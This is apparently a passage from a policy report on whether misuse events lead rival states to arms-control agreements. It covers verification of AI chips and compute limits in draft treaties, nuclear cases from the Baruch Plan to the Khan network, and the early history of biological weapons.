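As an invented example, suppose a government gains 10 from restraint if its rival complies and loses 10 if the rival cheats undetected. Light monitoring subtracts 0.6 from the government's payoff and reduces the loss from cheating to 6, while intensive monitoring subtracts 2 and reduces the loss to 2. Having no deal is worth 0.

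| Chance that the rival complies | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 | Informal understanding |
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 40% | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | Intensively monitored agreement |
| 10% | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 | No deal |

Doubt moves a trusting government from the first row to the second and a distrustful one from the fourth to the third, without either having to decide that its rival has become a friend.

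Vaynman's main case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and advisers in Moscow noted that Ronald Reagan was in trouble at home after the Iran-Contra scandal and the 1986 elections. She argues that these doubts probably made the treaty possible. She also studies the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which came after food riots in Egypt and a change of leadership in Israel.

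In her doctoral dissertation, which preceded the book and has the same title, Vaynman (2014) tested the argument on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. Leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, even after she controlled for other causes. But governments change far more often than adversaries sign agreements, so most upheavals evidently do not lead to one.

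### Whether a catastrophe would have the same effect

A catastrophe would work like a political upheaval only if it left governments less sure about each other, because Vaynman specifies that the new information has to confound what a government believed about its rival, not clarify it. Proof that the rival had carried out an attack would make everyone's view of it clearer. A government that had put the chance of the rival's compliance at 40 percent might now put it at 10 percent, and a deal that had been possible would no longer be.

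A government learns less about its rival from a terrorist attack. The attack could make each government wonder whether the other now takes the danger more seriously, and that kind of doubt makes a monitored agreement worth the risk. If investigators can't establish who was responsible, states may suspect one they had trusted, and may want formal monitoring where an informal understanding used to be enough.

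A catastrophe can also change the value of restraint, whereas a new leader may not. In the invented example, doubling that value to 20 makes an intensively monitored deal worthwhile at a 30 percent chance of compliance, but at 10 percent there is still no deal. So greater fear of the weapon helps only if governments think the other side is likely enough to comply. If the attack brings down a government or sets off mass protests, Vaynman's argument applies directly.

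This extension to catastrophes is an inference, because neither study measures the effect of a misuse event. Such events are too rare to settle the question statistically.

The technology data have other weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe did the grading themselves, and others could reasonably grade differently. For example, they class aircraft as easy to distinguish, but Coe and Vaynman thought air forces between the wars were hard to monitor. Both judgements are defensible, since the first concerns finished planes and the second concerns the factories that made them. Vaynman and Volpe also describe five of the 29 cases as neutral evidence. Some cases share a treaty, so the data provide fewer than 29 independent tests.

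They also set aside other causes, such as the balance of power, to isolate the effect of technology. This is a sensible way to study one factor, but the data then can't show how much the technology matters compared with fear, trust or a change of government. A misuse event would probably affect those other causes too.

### AI models and the chips that run them

AI looks like a bad candidate for a treaty on both attributes. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and it may look the same from outside in either case. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because outsiders would need to see the inner workings of systems that also support a country's other weapons and its industry.

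In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as the sensor readings that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty. AI researchers have no comparable instrument for detecting a dangerous model, and methods for interpreting models' internal workings aren't yet good enough to settle a dispute between governments.

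The usual reply is that hardware can be counted instead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that verification is practical because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

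The nuclear precedent partly supports this approach. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty monitor the material that goes into a bomb, much as AI inspectors would monitor the chips used to train a model. But Vaynman and Volpe excluded components from their data, which therefore don't show whether rivals would accept limits on chips.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their draft is therefore much stricter than one aimed only at misuse would need to be. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

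A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts would require international monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The second draft would give governments 120 days to register these chips and require them to update the register at least every 90 days. An international agency could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it matches the declaration. If the agency suspected a hidden site, a majority of its council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

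The thresholds and the chip limit work together. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so leaving small groups of chips unmonitored seems fairly safe. The same chips could reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, however, so compliance with the duty to report smaller runs would depend partly on honesty.

### What could defeat the limits

Hidden chips are the most immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and conclude that inspectors could control the chips they know about, and that new chips are traceable because the supply chain is narrow. Existing chips that a government hasn't declared are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but it located only about 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Epoch used public sources and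 looked only for large sites, so governments with police powers and sales records should do better.

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. That number of chips is more than 600 times the limit in the two drafts. At half speed, 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in two to three days, and 1,000 could do it in a little over three weeks. A treaty with these thresholds would therefore depend heavily on honest declarations, informers and intelligence agencies, at least until governments had found the chips that existed when it began.

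Better algorithms would make the problem worse because developers could reach the same capability with fewer chips. Developers might also learn to train a model across many small groups of chips. If a hundred groups of 16 H100s could work together without losing speed, they would reach the upper limit in about two weeks. Both drafts therefore restrict some AI research, which is harder to verify than hardware. The annotated draft suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. Few people may know how to build the most advanced models (one laboratory head said he would trust fewer than 150 with such a project), but their knowledge can spread more easily than chips.

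Counting chips also doesn't solve the problem of integration. A large data centre is easy to recognise, but it may serve banking, medical research and military planning, and none of those customers wants foreign inspectors there. States have usually accepted only limited inspections of technologies that are easy to recognise and widely used, whereas these drafts require continuous access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement. Technical methods may eventually let inspectors confirm what a chip did without revealing the data. Until then, the surest option is to switch off chips that inspectors can't check, which protects secrets but also prevents legitimate use.

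Limits on training would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but someone planning an attack could use a model that already exists. The proposal by Scher and colleagues deliberately preserves access to current AI. A treaty adopted after an AI-enabled attack might leave the tool used in that attack available, unless governments also controlled who could use it.

### Leaving the agreement

States are more likely to accept strict limits if they can leave when circumstances change, but the limits won't reassure anyone if leaving is too easy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of the exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

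Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took four months, so the remaining members would have time to respond if an outsider began catching up.

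*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is much tougher. It has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips during that time. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or military strikes if other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. This closes a loophole, but a great power that leaves because it fears a rival is unlikely to surrender the chips it wants for that competition. If the departing state had nuclear weapons, threatening to bomb its data centres would be extremely dangerous.

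An attack could also lead a state to leave an agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let either side withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Three months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave, arguing that the treaty kept the country from developing defences against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. The annotated AI draft uses almost the same withdrawal clause, so a government that suffered an AI-enabled attack could cite the attack as its reason to leave.

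## Nuclear weapons: from Hiroshima to the Khan network

In more than eighty years of arguing about how to control nuclear weapons, governments have tried nearly every available response, from secrecy laws to a treaty with inspectors. Five events between 1945 and 2004 led to new rules or serious attempts at them. Only the first, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, was a misuse event. The Cuban missile crisis was a near miss, and India's 1974 explosion was a weapons test. The last two were the discoveries of Iraq's secret bomb programme and of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The last four events therefore provide little evidence of how states behave after mass killing, but they are better evidence of what it takes to get rival states to accept a new rule after an alarming event.

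### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Scientists proposed putting the bomb under international control before it was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, suggested that countries share their research and let an international body inspect them.

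*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains how proposals for international control that would normally have looked naive became official policy within months of Hiroshima. People expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and the last one had discredited ordinary politics. Governments were already setting up the United Nations, so a new world body did not seem far-fetched. The physicists who had built the bomb were suddenly famous, and many campaigned for international control.

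In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the most detailed scheme for international control of atomic energy. It was largely the work of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants thought inspections would not be enough if each country kept its own uranium plants, so they proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the mines, the refineries and every other plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed could not be made into a weapon.

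This avoided the problem of telling civilian from military use. If only the Authority may enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants also proposed that the Authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of a long transition, and the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) envisaged at least four stages for the release of information alone.

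Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and the plan he presented in June 1946 was tougher on the Soviet Union than that report in three ways. First, inspection would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans had to reveal anything in return. Second, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, which might include atomic attack. Third, the United States would stop making bombs only once a control system was working and the punishments were in place. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian minister's cable home, gives this last clause in full.

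Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this order of steps gave the Americans a hidden veto of their own, because they could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets' only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it committed itself. Inspection would also have shown the United States which atomic sites to attack. American generals and newspaper columnists were openly recommending a preventive war, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell did for a time, so Soviet fears of inspection were not just an excuse.

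The dispute over the veto mattered less than it seemed to, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" within days of the speech. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, so he had little room to drop it.

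Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to disarm before there was any way to check on other countries. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up building his own bomb.

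In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American approach by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No control scheme could work without the Soviet Union, so its abstention defeated the proposal.

By then Congress had passed a national measure, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. It created a civilian commission to run the American programme and stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with every other country, even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime project. Zaidi and Dafoe think the fight over this law harmed the talks at the UN. The fight split opinion along party lines, and scientists who might have worked on the international plan spent their energy keeping the army out of the domestic programme.

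The law failed to keep the bomb American. The basic science was already public and the rest was mostly industrial effort, though many people believed in a single "atomic secret". The US government had published a primer on the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. Washington then saw less point in keeping secrets from the British and resumed sharing in 1958. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was all that survived of international control. It inspects plants but doesn't own them, and as Wasil and colleagues explain, it can't punish violators and has to report them to the Security Council.

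Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan's failure had several causes, each probably sufficient on its own. They doubt that clearer policymaking would have helped, and say that a deal would have been likely only with something as drastic as Stalin's early death or equal military strength on both sides. They acknowledge that this is one case and that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. Still, the problem of sequence looks hard to escape, because only one country had the bomb and any order of steps would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other. Hatz found that people who write about AI mostly treat the plan as a warning, although a few want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea.

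### Cuba and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to war before Khrushchev agreed to remove them. They had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for years, and even after the crisis they were still stuck on inspections through the winter and spring. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year, while Kennedy's negotiators asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven.

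Kennedy broke the deadlock in June 1963 with a speech at American University, in which he announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, because messages during the crisis had taken hours to arrive. This was easy to agree on, presumably because the hotline limited nobody's weapons. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, after less than two weeks of final negotiations.

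The negotiators avoided the inspection problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which a country can detect from outside with its own instruments. The treaty permits underground tests. The naval treaties between the wars similarly limited only the ships that governments could already count.

The proposal for a partial test ban predated the Cuban missile crisis. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Radioactive fallout had worried the public since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The crisis probably supplied some of the political support the ban had lacked, but so did the growing hostility between Moscow and Beijing, which gave Khrushchev a reason to improve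 relations with Washington.

More than 100 states signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, including the United States and the Soviet Union. France and China refused, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. The treaty is still in force and ended most fallout from nuclear testing. It did little to slow the arms race, since both superpowers went on to conduct more tests underground than they had above ground.

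### A treaty that followed no disaster

No catastrophe prompted the most important nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ireland had been asking the UN to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty. Talks then stalled because the United States was planning a nuclear force shared among NATO countries, and the Soviet Union did not want West Germans to have access to nuclear weapons. China's first nuclear test in 1964 made both superpowers more worried about which country would be next. The United States let the NATO plan lapse, and in August 1967 it and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties.

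The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build a bomb and agreed to let the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants, and in return could expect help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The nearest thing to a shock that year, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August, slowed the treaty down because it led the US Senate to put off its approval until the following March.

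France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. But nearly every other state is a member, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. Coe and Vaynman treat it as the main example of two rivals colluding to keep a weapon from everyone else. It also counts against the view that governments need a disaster before they will agree to anything.

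### India's test and the nuclear suppliers

India's bomb grew out of a policy of sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) recounts that President Eisenhower offered in 1953 to share American nuclear technology with countries that would forgo weapons, and that civilian reactors soon spread around the world. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully, but the agreements did not provide for international inspections.

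On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor. This is the clearest nuclear example of the dual-use problem, because the same reactor could do civilian research and make material for a bomb without being altered. India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The United States and the Soviet Union both had programmes at the time for digging canals and stimulating gas wells with nuclear explosives, so the claim was more plausible then than it sounds now. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had broken no treaty.

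Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the Indian test. Seven exporting countries formed a supplier group, which first met in London in 1975 and had published common rules for nuclear sales by 1978. Buyers had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes, and to allow inspections of what they bought. The suppliers also agreed to be careful about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Soviet Union took part from the start, as did France, which had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another committee of exporters had been drawing up a list of sensitive items since 1971, but the Indian test gave exporters a reason to go further and to bring in France.

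The United States wanted stricter export conditions than the Nuclear Suppliers Group would accept. Its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required most buyers, including existing customers, to open all their nuclear plants to inspectors, even those they had built themselves. India refused, so the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and France took over the contract in 1982. By acting alone, the United States had mostly just lost a customer. In 1992 the group adopted the same requirement, and after that India could not simply turn to another member.

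The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown to 48 members and still sets the rules for nuclear trade. In 2008 it exempted India from the inspection requirement because the United States urged it to. India, whose 1974 nuclear test had led the exporters to form the group, could then buy from them again without giving up its nuclear weapons.

### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was a more embarrassing failure because it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted IAEA inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council sent inspectors with much wider powers, who found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA had visited regularly before the war, but its inspectors had checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared.

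Iraq had also bought much of its equipment openly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list covered items made specially for nuclear use, but building centrifuges also requires machine tools, strong metals and electronics that ordinary factories use. The group, which had not held a full meeting for over a decade, met again in 1991 and agreed the next year to control dual-use goods like these as well. It acted quickly partly because it already existed and partly because its members needed nobody else's permission.

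Inspections took longer to fix. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state reports much more about its nuclear activities and inspectors can visit places it hasn't declared as nuclear sites. Inspectors can also take dust and soil samples, which can reveal hidden enrichment. North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors in 1993 had strengthened the case for the protocol. More than 140 states now apply it, but each state decides for itself whether to sign, so those under the most suspicion can stay out or, as Iran did in 2021, stop applying it.

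The end of the Cold War makes this episode hard to interpret. Russia and the United States had better relations than at any time since 1945, and neither had to open its own weapons sites, so a similar discovery during the 1950s might have led to nothing.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where he became a national hero for his part in the country's bomb. He later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private companies. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost immediately.

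The two best-known responses had begun before the ship sailed. President Bush announced one of them, the Proliferation Security Initiative, in May 2003. He had been embarrassed the previous December, when Spanish sailors boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because nobody had a legal basis for keeping the cargo. Members of the initiative promise to use their existing laws to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. It began with 11 countries, and more than 100 have since endorsed it, including Russia but not China. It has no treaty or permanent staff and gives its members no new powers at sea.

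Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 at the UN in September 2003, a few weeks before the seizure. American and British intelligence agencies had already been watching Khan for years, so officials may have been responding to a danger the public did not yet know about. The exposure of Khan's network then gave other states a reason to agree. The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously in April 2004, after the Americans dropped the word "interdict" to satisfy China. Pakistan held a temporary seat on the Council and voted in favour.

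That vote would have been unlikely if the resolution had treated Khan's sales as the work of the Pakistani state. The resolution concerns non-state actors, which fit the convenient account that Khan had acted alone out of greed. How much Pakistan's army knew remains disputed, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not press the matter. Blaming Khan alone was therefore partly a diplomatic choice, and it made a rule for all states possible.

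The resolution has no expiry date, and the Council has extended the life of its supervising committee to 2032. The network's customers proved harder to deal with. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. According to Wasil and colleagues, UN sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015 under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring by the IAEA. The deal came 13 years after the revelation. The United States, Russia and China all took part, but the United States abandoned the deal after three years.

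### Shock, shared interest or scarcity

| Event | First joint rule that rivals accepted | Time after the event | What the leading powers had to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | None | – | The US its bombs, the Soviet Union its plans for one |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline, then the test ban | 8 and 9 months | Tests above ground |
| No catastrophe | Non-Proliferation Treaty | – | The freedom to pass weapons to others |
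| India's test, 1974 | Suppliers' guidelines | More than 3 years | Some nuclear exports |
| Iraq's programme, 1991 | Controls on dual-use exports | About a year | Some industrial exports |
| Khan's network, 2003 | Resolution 1540 | About 7 months | Almost nothing |

The worst event, the atomic bombings of 1945, produced the most ambitious proposals but no agreement, which suggests that shock was not the main cause of agreements. Baruch doubted that fear was a sufficient motive, saying in *The Baruch Plan* (1946): "The terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them." Shock seems to explain the timing of responses better. The two fastest binding responses, the test ban and Resolution 1540, both followed a scare, and in both cases someone had already proposed the rule.

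The superpowers' shared interest fits the table better, but the argument can easily become circular, because one can always infer from an agreement that both sides must have wanted it. The last column is a fairer test, since one can work out how much a rule would make states give up before knowing whether anyone signed. Rivals agreed whenever they had to give up little, and failed to agree the one time they had to give up a lot. The pattern is fairly clear, though it rests on only six cases and on judgements about how much states would have given up.

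Each superpower wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in general but made exceptions for its friends. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from getting the bomb, and Khrushchev wasn't interested. In the 1980s the United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and this allowed Khan to keep operating.

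The third explanation is that nuclear weapons are easier to control because the materials are scarce. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) makes this point, describing nuclear energy as a defined set of techniques using specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Uranium ore is fairly common, but plutonium and uranium enriched enough for a bomb are scarce, and for decades only a few countries could make the equipment to produce them. This scarcity explains why a handful of exporters meeting in London could matter so much. It doesn't explain why states agreed in 1963 and not in 1946, because fissile material was hard to make in both years.

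In 1946 the belief that uranium was scarce may even have made agreement less likely. Zaidi and Dafoe show that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good ore and could not extract enough uranium from poor ore. Many officials therefore expected the American monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to trade it away. A country that believes it controls a bottleneck has an alternative to a treaty, at least until someone finds a way around the bottleneck. Khan's companies later got around the exporters' controls by having ordinary workshops make centrifuge parts from designs he had taken.

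### When one state's step leads to an agreement

Kennedy's promise of June 1963 preceded a treaty by eight weeks, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 helped to prevent one. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines why such steps turn out so differently. It covers measures that a state takes to reduce its weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. It studies Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, which helped to build momentum for a treaty, and two nuclear cases.

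In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August, the anniversary of Hiroshima. The halt lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Reagan administration saw the offer as propaganda. Gorbachev had gone public a day after writing to Reagan, and some officials believed that the Soviets had rushed through their own tests beforehand. The United States was developing new weapons and had more to lose from stopping. Its officials also remembered Khrushchev's moratorium of 1958, which had ended abruptly three years later, and were determined "never to be taken in again".

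The two countries began expert talks on testing in 1986, measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties they had signed in the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped to revive the subject, but it is hard to be sure because relations were improving for many other reasons.

In September 1991, after telephoning Gorbachev, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and take most of the others off its ships, whatever the Soviet Union did. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had put civilian control of the Soviet arsenal in doubt, and negotiating a treaty would have been too slow. The START treaty, signed that July, had taken most of a decade. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar measures, which his officials expected to save the Soviet budget about 11 billion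 roubles.

The 1991 cuts to short-range nuclear weapons are the clearest case of unilateral steps replacing an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union withdrew a whole category of weapons faster than they could have negotiated a treaty, but they never wrote the cuts into one, and no binding limit on short-range nuclear weapons exists today. A treaty would have been better because it could have included inspections, but it probably wasn't possible while the Soviet Union was falling apart.

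Bidgood and Revill suggest from these cases that a state that wants its rival to follow should speak to it privately first, choose a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and act when both sides are at a similar point in developing their weapons. A state that also wants a treaty should say what it would accept in the negotiations and prepare for them in advance. They stress that three American and Soviet cases can only suggest hypotheses. None of the three followed an attack, so the advice may not apply to a government whose voters want retaliation.

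Kennedy's pledge fits the advice well, though it is not one of their cases. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, so neither would fall behind by pausing. A proposal for a partial ban already existed, and Kennedy announced the pledge together with the talks that would use that proposal. The pledge was easy to reverse, which counts against it, but each side could detect a violation at once.

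Export laws work differently because they restrain other countries more than the one that passes them. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 eventually became a common rule because other suppliers could copy it without giving up any weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave other countries no such rule to adopt, and it meant that Britain and anyone else who wanted nuclear weapons would have to build their own.

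Some unilateral steps are useful even if they lead to no wider agreement. In an annex to the UNIDIR report, Rabia Akhtar points out that India and Pakistan have each refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without any treaty. She thinks this restraint gains time and makes the other side a little more predictable. In the same annex, Tong Zhao notes that Russia and China reacted badly when the United States gave up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles in 2022. He suggests that countries outside the rivalry should propose such steps, because a proposal from Washington now meets opposition simply for being American.

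The United States and Russia now rely on informal restraint themselves. New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty three years earlier, both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended. Dmitry Stefanovich, also in the annex, wrote in March 2026 that both sides still seemed to be doing so to some extent, but no inspectors are checking. Both countries are also modernising their forces, which Bidgood and Revill think may make a rival less likely to reciprocate a unilateral offer. In 2019 Russia made a similar promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region before the Americans did. The United States showed no interest in discussing it until early 2022, and Russia withdrew the promise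 in August 2025.

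## Biological weapons: from Unit 731 to the anthrax letters

The nuclear record contains only one misuse event, but states and groups have used biological weapons several times since the 1930s, so there are more government responses to study. Governments agreed on a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had 189 members at the start of 2026 according to CBW Events' *1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC/BTWC)*. No recent attack prompted the ban. The deadliest attacks had happened about thirty years earlier, and later attacks have mostly led to national laws.

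### Unit 731

During the 1930s and 1940s the Japanese army ran a large biological weapons programme in occupied China. Its best-known branch, Unit 731, worked near Harbin under an army doctor, Shiro Ishii. The unit infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases, and probably killed at least 3,000 of them. Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities, and soldiers contaminated wells with cholera and typhoid.

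Estimates of how many Chinese civilians died in these attacks run from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. The weapons were hard to control. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, the historian Tsuneishi Keiichi documents more than 10,000 Japanese casualties, including 1,700 deaths, from the army's own attacks in Zhejiang province.

After the war the United States occupied Japan and could have tried Ishii, but American officials gave him and his colleagues immunity in return for their research. They wanted data from human experiments that American scientists could not repeat, and a public trial would have shared it with the Soviet Union. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* describes two July 1947 memoranda by Charles Willoughby, the occupation's head of intelligence, which show that the Americans also gave the scientists cash and other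 rewards. *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, recounts how Soviet officials pushed for the Tokyo war crimes trials to hear the evidence, but the Americans kept it out. In 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve captured Japanese itself, and the United States dismissed the trial as propaganda.

Japan's biological attacks, the worst of the century, led to no new rule. But they are a poor test of whether shared fear produces treaties, because American secrecy meant that few people outside China were afraid. They better support the view that an attack makes a weapon more attractive. The United States had started its own biological programme during the war, and its first response to the attacks was to find out what Ishii had learned.

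### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

By 1969 the United States had a working biological arsenal. On 25 November that year Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy the arsenal, whatever other countries did, and limit its biological research to defence. CISSM (2019), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes the biologist Matthew Meselson and his co-authors, who found it unusual that a major possessor had renounced a whole class of weapons without first negotiating a treaty.

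Nixon was responding to bad publicity. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and critics of the Vietnam War were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides. The declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that the weapons were dangerous and of little use. The president's science advisers also recommended destroying the stocks.

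The military case for keeping biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to work, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also cheap, so their spread would have helped poorer countries more than the United States. Nixon expected political credit too. According to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have given them up.

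The renunciation was incomplete. Nixon's order allowed offensive research where defence required it, and in 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock that included 100 grams of anthrax. Soviet officials suspected that the American programme had never ended. Wampler thinks revelations like these probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But they can't explain its expansion in the early 1970s, which began before the inquiry.

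### A treaty without inspectors

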